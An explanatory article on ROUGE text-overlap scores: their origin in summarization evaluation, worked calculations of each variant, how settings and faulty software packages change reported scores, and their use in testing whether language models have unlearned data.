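# ROUGE: Scoring Generated Text by Word Overlap, and Where the Score Misleads

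## Judging a generated text against a reference answer

ROUGE is a family of scores that measure how much wording a generated text shares with a reference text. The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. Chin-Yew Lin of the University of Southern California presented the scores in a 2004 paper, *ROUGE*, as a way to test programs that summarize news articles. Researchers have since applied them to other kinds of generated text, among them the answers that language models give to questions. (A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which word comes next; chatbots run on such models.)

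This kind of scoring compares a candidate, the text a model produced, with a reference. The reference is a text someone has already written that counts as a good response to the same request. A program must score how close the two are without understanding either text or having access to the facts. It treats "doctor" and "physician" as different strings of letters. But it can split both texts into pieces and count the pieces they share.

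*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for language models, includes the question "What position has Stuart McDonald MP been appointed to?" The model GPT-4 wrote the question from a BBC news article, and the reference answer is "The SNP's new treasurer" (the SNP is the Scottish National Party). If a model replied that McDonald will run the party's finances, most people would accept the answer, but a program that counts shared words would find only one, "the".

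### Counting shared words

Researchers call the pieces tokens. In ROUGE, a token is usually a word, while a language model's tokens are often fragments of words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so one word is a unigram and two consecutive words are a bigram.

Take as the reference a sentence that Lin used for illustration, "police killed the gunman", and as the candidate "the gunman died". Two of the candidate's three words occur in the reference. Precision is the share of the candidate found in the reference, here 2/3, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the reference found in the candidate, here 2/4, or 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

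F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 in this case is 0.57. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a high F1 requires both to be high. The same pair of sentences scores lower on bigrams. The reference contains three bigrams and the candidate two, and they share only "the gunman", which gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.4. Longer n-grams are harder to match because neighbouring words must also agree.

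Precision can be high for a candidate that is too short, and recall can be high for one that is too long. The one-word candidate "gunman" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25. A candidate that reproduced the whole newspaper would probably have perfect recall against this reference but a precision close to zero.

A language model can give many different answers to one question, so the score also depends on how the candidate is chosen. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some rule then picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, adds it to the text and repeats until the model produces a stop signal. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a test built on questions about invented authors, scores greedy answers. Greedy decoding gives essentially the same answer each time, which makes the score repeatable, but the score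 doesn't reflect how likely the other answers were. If a model puts a probability of 51% on starting its reply with a refusal and 49% on starting it with the correct name, the greedy answer is the refusal, and the score doesn't show that the name was almost as likely.

### From human assessors to a word count

Lin wanted to relieve the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a program that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran every year from 2001. Nenkova (2005), in *Automatic Text Summarization of Newswire*, describes it as the main forum where researchers compared summarizing systems on a shared test set. In the early rounds, a system had to summarize either a single article in 100 words or a set of about ten documents on one subject in 50 to 400 words.

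Before ROUGE, an assessor at NIST wrote an "ideal" summary and compared each system's summary with it. For each sentence of the ideal summary, the assessor marked the system's sentences that shared some of its content and judged whether they expressed all, most, some, hardly any or none of it. Later rounds used clauses instead of sentences and a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The average over all the clauses was the system's coverage score, a hand-scored form of recall that measured how much of the reference appeared in the candidate. ROUGE also compares a candidate with a reference, but it counts overlapping words instead of relying on an assessor's judgment.

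One reason to automate this comparison was the time that manual evaluation takes. Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of DUC, covering content and a few questions about language quality, would take more than 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. That might be feasible once a year, but not every time a developer changes a summarizer and wants to know the same day whether the change helped.

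The assessors were also not always consistent. Many systems copied sentences from the article, so assessors often judged the same sentence several times. In *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries* (2002), Lin and Hovy examined the 5,921 judgements from the 2001 single-document task. In 1,076 of them (18%), the same text had received more than one score against the same part of the ideal summary, and in 143 it had received three different scores. The rate in the multi-document task was lower, at 7.6%. Even so, when Lin and Hovy allowed for this inconsistency, they could produce 162 different rankings of the 16 entrants, although the entrants fell into groups that stayed in the same order.

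In Lin and Hovy's data, a second person's summary of the same article covered only about 40% of the ideal summary, and about 29% in the multi-document task. Two competent people who summarize the same material choose different things to include. Any single reference is therefore one good answer among many, and Lin and Hovy concluded that a fair evaluation needs more than one reference.

Machine translation researchers had faced the same expense and had recently found a popular remedy. In 2001 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy), which compares a machine's translation with one or more human translations. It computes the precision of the candidate's n-grams at lengths from one word to four and takes a weighted average of the four figures. Because a very short translation can have high precision, as the one-word candidate "gunman" did, BLEU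 also penalizes brevity.

Lin and Hovy ran IBM's script, which was built for a different task, unmodified on the 2001 DUC summaries and compared its ranking of the systems with the assessors'. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The results were encouraging. For single articles, the correlation was 0.66 with one reference summary and 0.82 with three. For sets of documents, it was 0.67 with one reference and 0.70 with three.

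A year later, Lin and Hovy adapted the score to summaries in *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2003). They replaced precision with recall because the human evaluation at DUC essentially measured recall. They also questioned BLEU's credit for long matches. If the reference contains "United States of America", a summary scores higher for repeating the full phrase than for saying only "United States", although the shorter name is the better choice in a summary. Unigram recall followed the assessors more closely than the average over four n-gram lengths. With very common words such as "the" left out, its rank correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.88 to 0.99 across the tasks, compared with 0.55 to 0.88 for the average.

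Lin's 2004 software package grew out of this work. ROUGE-N is recall over n-grams of a chosen length. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The package had two other variants, and DUC adopted three of the four measures that year. To test them, Lin compared each system's average ROUGE score, typically over dozens or hundreds of summaries, with its average coverage score from human judges. Good agreement between these averages is evidence that ROUGE can rank systems roughly correctly. It is much weaker evidence that a particular high-scoring text is good, because errors on single texts can cancel out in an average.

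### Machine unlearning

ROUGE has since been used beyond summaries, in work on machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows the influence of chosen training data. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, some of it private or copyrighted, and the people concerned may later want their material removed. Lee and colleagues mention the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and several copyright lawsuits as sources of such demands. The data that the model should forget are called the forget set, and the data that it should still know are called the retain set. Maini and colleagues consider a private person mentioned in only one Wikipedia article. A model may be able to answer questions about that person, and the aim is to remove that ability without changing the rest of the model.

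An obvious way to unlearn a forget set perfectly is to delete it and train a new model from scratch on the remaining data. This retain model is the standard for success. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define unlearning strictly in *Position*. Because training involves chance, the same data can yield slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models trained without the forget set. It is approximate if some measure of the distance between the two distributions stays below a fixed tolerance. Under this definition, the target is whatever the retain model would do, which can include answering a few questions about the forget set correctly, by a lucky guess or from related knowledge.

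Retraining is far too expensive to be the everyday method. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs behind its released models, such as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows training costs rising about 3.5-fold a year. Deletion requests also keep coming, and Lee and colleagues note that the GDPR allows 30 days to fulfil one, so two requests that arrive 31 days apart could not share a retraining run. An older idea was to split the training data into shards and train a separate small model on each, so that a deletion would affect only one of them. In *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) judge this rarely practical for modern language models because it needs a special training pipeline from the start and much extra storage. Most current methods instead adjust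 the finished model, for instance by running the training procedure in reverse on the forget set so that its text becomes less likely.

Such shortcuts don't guarantee forgetting, so testers use ROUGE to check the result. They ask the adjusted model questions about the forget set, compare its answers with the references, and take a low score as a sign of forgetting. *GONE* (2026) defines "unlearning efficacy" as one minus ROUGE-L recall on the forget set, so higher is better. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) reports ROUGE-L recall on both the forget set and the retain set, alongside newer measures of whether the model still has the knowledge.

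### What an overlap score allows one to infer

A ROUGE score measures how much the words of two texts overlap. People use it to support claims about other things, such as the quality of a summary, the correctness of an answer or the contents of a model. What can we infer about these from a high or low score?

Word overlap can be high when the meaning is wrong and low when it is right. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the candidate "the gunman killed police" has perfect unigram precision and recall because it contains the same four words, but it reports the opposite event. "Officers shot the attacker dead" reports much the same event as the reference but shares only one word with it, for a recall of 0.25. Lin and Hovy wrote in 2002 that no n-gram method could overcome the problem of paraphrase and synonyms without many reference summaries, but most tests of language models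 supply one reference for each question.

ROUGE is even harder to interpret in unlearning, where a lack of shared wording is taken to show a lack of knowledge. A model that has lost the information will usually score low, but so will one that still has it and refuses to answer or words the answer differently, and one so damaged that it produces gibberish. Yoon and colleagues add that the lowest score need not be the best. An unlearned model is supposed to match a retain model, which may well give partly correct answers and so score above zero. A model that refuses every question scores close to zero and behaves quite differently from the retain model.

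## How ROUGE scores are calculated

A ROUGE score counts the pieces that two texts share and divides by the number of pieces in one of them. Depending on the variant, a piece can be a single word, a run of words, a pair of words with others in between, or the longest list of words that both texts contain in the same order. Lin illustrated most of the variants with short sentences about police and a gunman, which are easy to score by hand.

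### ROUGE-N

With one reference, ROUGE-N is n-gram recall:

ROUGE-N = n-grams shared by reference and candidate / n-grams in the reference

A text of m words contains m − n + 1 n-grams, so "police killed the gunman" has four unigrams, three bigrams and two trigrams. A match counts the same wherever it occurs in the candidate.

ROUGE-N counts a repeated n-gram as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The candidate "the the the the" contains four words that occur in "police killed the gunman", but ROUGE-1 counts only one match, because the reference contains "the" only once. The recall is therefore 0.25 instead of 1. Schluter (2017), in *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE*, writes this rule as an intersection of multisets, which are unordered collections that can contain the same item more than once.

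Precision uses the same number of matches but divides by the number of n-grams in the candidate.

### Weighting recall against precision

F1 gives recall and precision equal weight. The general formula has a weight β, where R is recall and P is precision:

F = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

With β = 1 this is F1, and a larger β gives recall more weight. For the earlier candidate "the gunman died" (precision 0.67, recall 0.5), F falls from 0.57 with β = 1 to 0.53 with β = 2 and 0.501 with β = 10. As β grows, the terms without β² become negligible, and the formula approaches β² × R × P / (β² × P), which equals R. Lin set β to a very large number for DUC, so the scores there were effectively recall.

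Lin (2005) explains in *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package* that recall alone worked because DUC limited the length of summaries. Under a 100-word limit, a system can't raise its recall simply by writing more. If all candidates also have the same length, precision ranks them in the same order as recall, because each score is the number of matches divided by a fixed length, the reference's for recall and the candidates' for precision. The software could enforce a limit by scoring only a set number of words or bytes from the start of each summary.

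Answers from language models often have no such limit, and then a recall score can be high just because the answer is long. Lin's notes recommend precision and F for cases without an enforced length, and from version 1.5 the software reported all three numbers. It expressed the weighting with a number α between 0 and 1 instead of β:

F = 1 / (α / P + (1 − α) / R), where α = 1 / (1 + β²)

The parameter α sets how the F score weights precision against recall. The default of 0.5 gives F1, 0 gives recall alone, and 1 gives precision alone. The TensorFlow library uses the same convention. Its documentation gives an example with α = 1, the candidate "a b" and the reference "b". Recall is 1 and precision is 0.5, and F is also 0.5 because α = 1 ignores recall.

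### ROUGE-L and the longest common subsequence

Bigrams capture word order only between adjacent words. Suppose the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the two candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". The first candidate is real output from a translation program, according to Lin and Och's *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using Longest Common Subsequence* (2004). ROUGE counts "kill" and "killed" as different words unless the user has the software strip word endings first, so each candidate shares only one of the reference's three bigrams, "the gunman". Both therefore have a ROUGE-2 of 1/3, although the first describes the right event in poor grammar and the second reverses who killed whom.

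ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence (LCS). For a reference of m words and a candidate of n words:

recall = length of LCS / m

precision = length of LCS / n

The F formula then combines the two. The LCS of the reference and "police kill the gunman" is "police the gunman", three words long, so ROUGE-L is 3/4, or 0.75. For "the gunman kill police" the LCS is "the gunman", and ROUGE-L is 2/4, or 0.5. The sentence with the right event now scores higher. (All the sentences have four words, so recall, precision and F1 are equal.)

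ROUGE-L also needs no choice of n. Lin and Och point out another advantage over BLEU, which multiplies together its precisions at different n-gram lengths. A single sentence that shares no four-word run with any reference therefore gets a BLEU score of zero, however many shorter matches it has. ROUGE-L is above zero if even one word matches, which makes it more usable on short texts such as a one-sentence answer. ROUGE-L can never exceed the unigram F1, because it counts shared words only when they come in the same order.

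The standard way to find the LCS is dynamic programming, which solves the problem for the beginnings of the two texts and extends the solution one word at a time. A program could in principle list every subsequence of one text and look for each in the other, but the number of subsequences grows too quickly. A four-word sentence has 16 (including the empty one), while a 100-word text has more than 10^30.

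The table below does so for the reference "police killed the gunman", which runs down the side, and the candidate "the gunman police killed", which runs across the top. Each cell holds the length of the LCS of the reference up to that row and the candidate up to that column. The cells in the "start" row and column are 0, because an empty text shares nothing with any other. Two rules fill in the rest:

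- If the row's word and the column's word are the same, the cell is one more than the cell diagonally above and to the left.
- If they differ, the cell is the larger of the cell above and the cell to the left.

| | start | the | gunman | police | killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **police** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **killed** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **the** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
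| **gunman** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the "police" row, "the" and "gunman" don't match, so their cells stay at 0. "Police" matches, so its cell becomes 0 + 1 = 1. "Killed" doesn't match, so its cell takes the 1 from the cell to its left.

In the "killed" row, the cell in the "police" column copies the 1 from above. In the "killed" column, the words match, so we add 1 to the 1 in the cell diagonally above and to the left. This gives 2, the length of the subsequence "police killed".

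In the "the" row, the words match in the "the" column, so that cell becomes 1. The "gunman" and "police" cells keep that 1, and the "killed" cell copies the 2 from above.

In the "gunman" row, the "gunman" column matches. The cell diagonally above the match holds 1, for "the", so the matching cell becomes 2, for "the gunman". The last two columns stay at 2.

The bottom-right cell holds 2, the length of the LCS, so ROUGE-L is 2/4. The cell above it and the cell to its left also hold 2, one for "police killed" and the other for "the gunman". The rule takes the larger number instead of adding them, so only one of the two phrases counts. As a result, "the gunman police killed", which contains every word of the reference, gets the same ROUGE-L as "the gunman kill police".

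The number of cells is the product of the two texts' lengths in words, so comparing two 100-word texts takes 10,000 simple steps, which a computer does almost instantly.

### Texts of several sentences

A good summary may present the same facts as the reference in a different order, and ROUGE-L would penalize this if it treated each text as one long string. For summaries, Lin therefore compared each reference sentence with every candidate sentence separately and took the union of the matches, which includes every reference word that belongs to at least one of the longest common subsequences.

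Lin's example uses a reference sentence of five words, w1 w2 w3 w4 w5, and a candidate with two sentences:

- w1 w2 w6 w7 w8
- w1 w3 w8 w9 w5

The LCS of the reference sentence and the candidate sentence w1 w2 w6 w7 w8 is "w1 w2". For the candidate sentence w1 w3 w8 w9 w5, it is "w1 w3 w5". The union is "w1 w2 w3 w5", so four of the five reference words count and recall is 4/5. For a whole summary, recall is the sum of these union counts over all the reference sentences, divided by the total number of words in the reference. Precision is the same sum divided by the total number of words in the candidate, here 4/10.

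The order of the candidate's sentences doesn't affect the union LCS. If the candidate began with w1 w3 w8 w9 w5 and continued with w1 w2 w6 w7 w8, an LCS over the whole string would find only three words in order, "w1 w3 w5", and recall would fall to 3/5, while the union LCS would still be 4/5. An older score from the summarizer MEAD also compared sentences, but it kept only the best-matching candidate sentence for each reference sentence, so it would also give 3/5 here.

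Google's widely available *Python ROUGE Implementation* offers both calculations. "rougeL" treats each text as a single string, while "rougeLsum" splits each text into sentences at line breaks and uses the union. The two give the same result when both texts are a single sentence.

### ROUGE-W

An LCS can have gaps of any size, so ROUGE-L doesn't distinguish an unbroken phrase from the same words scattered across a sentence. Lin's example has a reference of seven words, written as letters, and two candidates:

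- reference: A B C D E F G
- unbroken candidate: A B C D H I K
- scattered candidate: A H B K C I D

In both cases, the LCS is "A B C D" and ROUGE-L is 4/7, or 0.571. ROUGE-W, the weighted version, uses a function f that gives one run of consecutive matches more credit than the same number of matches in separate pieces. In the example, f(k) = k², where k is the length of a run.

The program fills in the same kind of table as before, with a second table that records how long the current run is. Each match that extends a run of length k adds f(k + 1) − f(k) to the total. In the unbroken candidate, the four matches add 1, 3, 5 and 7, for a total of 16. In the scattered candidate every match starts a new run and adds 1, for a total of 4. The program then divides by f(7) = 49, the total for a perfect match, and takes the square root to undo the squaring:

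unbroken candidate: √(16/49) = 4/7 = 0.571

scattered candidate: √(4/49) = 2/7 = 0.286

The unbroken candidate scores the same as under ROUGE-L, while the scattered candidate loses half its score. Squaring penalizes scattered matches harshly. When Lin tested ROUGE-W against human judgements, he used k to the power 1.2, which would give the scattered candidate about 0.45.

### ROUGE-S and ROUGE-SU

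ROUGE-S counts skip-bigrams, which are pairs of words in the order they occur, with any number of words in between. A text of m words has m(m − 1)/2 of them. "Police killed the gunman" has six: "police killed", "police the", "police gunman", "killed the", "killed gunman" and "the gunman". Recall is the number of shared pairs divided by the number in the reference, and precision is the number of shared pairs divided by the number in the candidate.

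ROUGE-S gives different scores to the two sentences that ROUGE-L scores the same. "The gunman police killed" shares two pairs with the reference ("the gunman" and "police killed") and scores 2/6, while "the gunman kill police" shares only "the gunman" and scores 1/6. "Police kill the gunman" shares three pairs and scores 3/6. Lin considered this ranking more intuitive than ROUGE-L's.

ROUGE-S gives a completely reversed sentence the same score as an unrelated one. "Gunman the killed police" has no pair in common with the reference, so its ROUGE-S is zero. ROUGE-SU fixes this by counting single words as well as pairs, so the reference has ten units, six pairs and four words. A program can do this by adding a marker at the beginning of each text, so that every word also forms a pair with the marker.

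The table shows the scores of Lin's candidates, with recall and precision weighted equally.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-S | ROUGE-SU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| the gunman kill police | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| the gunman police killed | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| gunman the killed police | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

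ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so the two candidates that contain all four words have perfect scores. ROUGE-2 is highest for "the gunman police killed", which keeps two of the reference's two-word phrases. ROUGE-L is highest for "police kill the gunman", where only one word has changed. ROUGE-S also ranks "police kill the gunman" above "the gunman police killed", because it shares one more word pair with the reference. ROUGE-SU gives them the same score because it also counts single words, and "the gunman police killed" shares one more of those.

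These scores don't measure whether a sentence is right about who did what to whom. They depend on word order, which often but not always indicates this in English. "The gunman was killed by police" reports the same event as the reference, and "the gunman killed police" reports the opposite. But the correct sentence has a lower F1 than the wrong one on both ROUGE-L (0.40 against 0.50) and ROUGE-S (0.10 against 0.17). Both sentences share only "the gunman" with the reference in the right order, and the correct one scores lower because it is two words longer.

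In a long text, most skip-bigrams join words that have little to do with each other. A 100-word summary has 99 ordinary bigrams but 4,950 skip-bigrams, including pairs such as "the the" or "of in" that match by accident. Limiting the number of words allowed between the two reduces these accidental matches. With a maximum gap of zero, ROUGE-S is the same as bigram overlap. ROUGE-S4 allows at most four words in between, which leaves 485 pairs in the 100-word summary.

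### More than one reference

A reference is only one of many good answers, and DUC collected two to four references per item, depending on the year. There are several ways to turn them into one score, and the results can differ noticeably.

Suppose that the candidate is "the gunman died" and that there are three references:

| Reference | Words shared | ROUGE-1 recall |
|---|---|---|
| police killed the gunman | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
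| the gunman died after a shootout with police | 3 of 8 | 0.38 |
| officers shot the attacker dead | 1 of 5 | 0.20 |

Lin's main formula for ROUGE-N pools the references. It adds up the matches over all of them and divides by the total number of n-grams in all of them:

pooled ROUGE-N = sum of matches over all references / sum of n-grams over all references

In the example this is (2 + 3 + 1) / (4 + 8 + 5) = 6/17, or 0.35. A word that occurs in several references counts several times, so the formula favours candidates that use words the references share. Lin's *Looking for a Few Good Metrics*, also from 2004, cites an experiment by Hori and colleagues in support. They had 25 people summarize each of 50 utterances from Japanese television news, and a score that gave extra credit for shared words was more stable than two that did not. However, the shared words can be unimportant. In the example,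 "the" has the most weight, since it occurs in all three references.

Lin's 2004 paper also gives another rule, which scores the candidate against each reference separately and keeps the highest score. (The printed formula uses "argmax", which would return the best reference, but the text makes clear that Lin means the maximum score.) In the example, the maximum is 0.50. This rule suits cases where a candidate only has to resemble one acceptable text.

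When there are several references, Lin and Och calculate ROUGE-L from the highest recall and the highest precision, which can come from different references. For example, the candidate "The gunman died" has its highest recall, 0.5, against "police killed the gunman" and its highest precision, 1, against the reference that begins "the gunman died". Together these give an F1 of 0.67, although the candidate's best F1 against any single reference is 0.57.

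Taking the maximum complicates comparisons between programs and people. The references are often the only human summaries available, so a person's summary has to be scored against the others, which leaves one fewer to match. A program scored against the full set would have an unfair advantage. Lin's solution, jackknifing, leaves out each of the M references in turn, takes the maximum over the remaining M − 1, and averages the M results. In the example, the maximum is 0.38 when "police killed the gunman" is left out and 0.50 when either of the other references is, so the jackknifed score is 0.46. To score people, the software compares each reference with the other M − 1 in the same way and averages the results.

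In the 2004 paper, Lin wrote that the early software used jackknifing for every score, but in notes from 2005 Lin wrote that versions before 1.5 averaged over the references. From version 1.5, users could choose between the average (0.36 in the example) and the best match (0.50). Lin recommended the average for summaries, because many different summaries can be equally good, and the best match for translations and definition questions, where matching one accepted answer is enough. Current packages such as Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score* still offer both options.

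Because the scores are averaged across references, no candidate can get a perfect score unless all the references contain exactly the same n-grams, a limit that Schluter examined. In the example, an exact copy of "police killed the gunman" would average 0.53, because it scores 1 against that reference but 0.38 and 0.20 against the other two. In one set of documents from DUC 2004, a single reference contained about 60 different word stems. The four references together contained about 160, and 136 of these were missing from at least one reference. When Schluter scored one human summary against the other three across the DUC 2004 data, ROUGE-1 was 39.92 and ROUGE-2 was 9.39 on a scale of 0 to 100.

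Schluter also looked for the highest score that a summary made only of sentences from the articles could reach. A search that used the references to choose the sentences reached a ROUGE-1 of 50.5. A score of 40 on this test is about what a competent person gets, so it doesn't mean that a summary is only 40% of the way to being good.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

These formulas all give every token equal weight. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the candidates "police killed the hostage" and "police killed a gunman" each match three of the four words, and they tie on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and ROUGE-S. The hostage sentence scores higher on ROUGE-2, 0.67 against 0.33, because replacing the last word breaks only one bigram, while replacing "the" breaks two. The original software could leave out very common words such as "the", which helps in this case, but it would still give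 "gunman" no more weight than "police".

The formulas also use only the candidate and the reference, not the question, so words in the reference that answer the question count no more than words that repeat it or fill out the sentence. For the MUSE question about Stuart McDonald's appointment, the reference answer is "The SNP's new treasurer". The wrong answer "the SNP's new leader" has a ROUGE-L recall of 0.75 if "SNP's" counts as one word, while the correct answer "treasurer" has a recall of 0.25.

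The ROUGE formulas do not count synonyms as matches. Lin's slides for the 2004 workshop where ROUGE first appeared list matching "at concept level", including synonyms and paraphrases, as ongoing work.

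## How settings and software change a reported score

The best system at DUC in 2004 was CLASSY 04. In *A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries*, Hong, Conroy and colleagues found three different published figures for its ROUGE-1 recall on the same 50 sets of news articles: 39.1%, 38.3% and 30.8%. The researchers who reported them had run the ROUGE software with different settings.

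Most of the gap comes from very common words such as "the" and "of", known as stop words. Conroy, Schlesinger and O'Leary (2006) removed them before counting to get the 30.8% reported in *Topic-Focused Multi-document Summarization Using an Approximate Oracle Score*. Almost every English text contains stop words, so they match easily, and a score without them is usually lower. The candidate "the gunman died" has a recall of 2/4 against "police killed the gunman", but without "the" its recall is 1/3. With the same setting, the eight people who wrote summaries for the 2004 task scored between 30.2% and 36.8%, so 30.8% was a good result.

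The two higher figures both include stop words but use different length limits. The 38.3% is for summaries cut off at 665 bytes, the official limit that year. *A Subjective Logic Framework for Multi-Document Summarization* (Manna, Gao and Coke, 2012) reports 39.1% for summaries cut off at 100 words. A byte limit allows more words if the words are short, and more words usually mean higher recall.

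Hong and colleagues then scored CLASSY 04 again and got 37.6%. They used a 100-word limit, kept stop words and reduced words to their stems, as Manna and colleagues had done. The two teams reported almost identical settings, yet their results differ by 1.5 points. The cause must be something neither team reported, perhaps how they prepared the files.

Comparing scores computed with different settings can reverse a ranking. Hong and colleagues scored 12 systems with the same settings, and the lowest ROUGE-1 score, 35.3%, went to a system that picks sentences full of frequent words. Compared with one published score of 30.8% for CLASSY 04, that system would seem to be 4.5 points better, but it is 2.3 points worse when both are scored with the same settings. The highest-scoring of the newer systems was only 2.2 points ahead of CLASSY 04, while the three published scores for CLASSY 04 differ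 by up to 8.3 points.

### The choices behind a score

Anyone who calculates a ROUGE score makes at least these choices:

- **Variant.** ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L can give the same candidate very different scores.
- **Recall, precision or F.** An F score also needs a weight, β.
- **Stemming.** If the software strips word endings, "police kill the gunman" has a perfect score against "police killed the gunman" on every variant.
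- **Stop words.** The software can count them or leave them out.
- **Tokenization.** A program has to decide what counts as a word. Against the reference "The SNP's new treasurer", the wrong answer "the SNP's new leader" has a recall of 0.75 if "SNP's" is one word and 0.80 if the program splits it at the apostrophe. For ROUGE-L on longer texts, the program also has to decide where sentences end.
- **Truncation.** The software can cut texts off, as it did for CLASSY 04, or score them whole.
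- **References.** With several references, the software can average the scores or take the best match.

Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, measured how much several of these choices matter. The test data were CNN and Daily Mail news articles, with each article's bullet-point highlights as the reference. In place of a model, a rule copied each article's first three sentences. Grusky kept these texts fixed and changed only the settings. The table shows the change in score, in points on a scale of 0 to 100, from a baseline of F1 computed with Lin's original software, without stemming and with stop words included.

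| Change of setting | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply stemming | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Leave out stop words | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Split sentences at every full stop | 0 | 0 | −3.44 |
| Don't split sentences at all | 0 | 0 | −11.17 |
| Report recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| *Average gap between the top five models* | *0.50* | *0.18* | *0.53* |

The last row gives the average difference between the five best models on this data at the time. Stemming alone raises ROUGE-1 by about three times that difference. Grusky suspects that roughly half of published scores use stemming.

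Reporting recall has a large effect because three full sentences are usually longer than the highlights, so recall is well above precision. ROUGE-L drops when sentences aren't split because the software then treats each text as one string and penalizes facts that come in a different order.

These effects would differ on other data. Splitting text into words with a different tool changed Grusky's scores by less than 0.01 points, while the apostrophe in "SNP's" changes a score by 5 points on the same scale. A single word affects the score of a four-word answer much more than the score of a summary several sentences long.

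### What papers report

Readers can allow for different settings only if they know them. Grusky therefore reviewed how researchers report ROUGE, starting from about 110,000 papers on machine learning and language processing published up to the end of 2022. Grusky used automatic rules and manual checks to find 2,834 papers that calculated ROUGE scores, 831 of which had code to examine.

Only 5% of the 2,834 papers listed their ROUGE settings. A third released code, but only 12% released code with a usable ROUGE evaluation. Just 6% tested for statistical significance or used bootstrapping, which draws many random samples of the test items to see how much the average varies. This variation can be larger than the differences between systems. The 30.8% score that Conroy and colleagues reported had a 95% confidence interval of 29.3% to 32.3%.

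Grusky classed a paper as reproducible if it named both its package and its settings, named a package that has no settings, or included the complete evaluation in its code. Only 20% of the papers passed. Grusky compares this with the 39% of psychology studies that other researchers replicated in a large project, but the two figures measure different things. The psychologists reran the experiments to check whether the results held, while Grusky checked only whether a paper gave enough detail to try, without running the code.

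### Packages with scoring errors

Lin's original software is a Perl script, but many researchers use other packages. Some run Lin's script behind a more convenient interface, and others compute the scores with their own code. Grusky tested 17 of these packages on about 13,000 summaries and compared their scores with those from version 1.5.5 of Lin's script. All but one package had errors, and the correct one comes bundled with a faulty package of the same name.

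Only 35% of the papers cited a ROUGE package, and 76% of those citations (755 of 999) were to software with scoring errors. Grusky estimates that more than 2,000 papers used such software, assuming that papers without a citation used it at the same rate.

Some packages fail only under certain settings, so the 76% doesn't mean that three quarters of the scores are badly wrong. One package, which accounts for 125 of the 755 citations, always applies stemming, so its scores match Lin's exactly when a researcher wants stemming and are wrong otherwise.

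Other errors affect every user. A Microsoft package that researchers commonly use to evaluate image captions calculates an F score with β = 1.2 instead of 1. Grusky traced the 1.2 through the history of the code and concluded that a programmer had confused the setting in Lin's software that weights precision against recall with the exponent in ROUGE-W, which is usually 1.2. On the news summaries, the mistake raised ROUGE-L by 1.21 points. It raises a score only when recall is higher than precision. The score for "The gunman died", where precision is higher, drops from 0.57 to 0.56.

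Another package treats every letter as a word. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", the sentence "It rained all night in London" should get a ROUGE-1 of zero, because the two share no words. The package gives it a recall of 0.67, because 14 of the reference's 21 letters also occur in the sentence about rain. Grusky used this package to score the rule that copies an article's first three sentences. The rule's ROUGE-1 rose from 40.34 to 73.89, while the best real model in the comparison scored 47.78. Grusky presented the result as a joke, under the name Rogue-3, but pointed out that the package runs Lin's official script, so a paper could truthfully claim to have used that script.

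### Recall and F1 in tests of unlearning

Two of the main tests of unlearning also differ in whether they use recall or F1. TOFU, the test with invented authors, reports ROUGE-L recall, while MUSE, the source of the question about Stuart McDonald, reports ROUGE-L F1. The table compares a correct but long-winded answer to the McDonald question with other possible answers. The reference is "The SNP's new treasurer", with "SNP's" counted as one word.

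| Answer | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The SNP's new treasurer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Thank you for your question. According to recent news reports, Stuart McDonald MP is the SNP's new treasurer. | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| The SNP's new leader | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The SNP's new leader, whip, chair or treasurer | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The long-winded answer contains the whole reference, so its recall is 1.00. Only 4 of its 18 words match, so its precision is 0.22 and its F1 is 0.36, less than half the F1 of the wrong answer "The SNP's new leader". If a model gave the four-word reference answer before unlearning and the long-winded one afterwards, its F1 would fall by 64% even though the second answer still states the fact. Its recall would stay at 1.00. But recall is also 1.00 for the answer that lists four possible jobs, which a model could produce by guessing.

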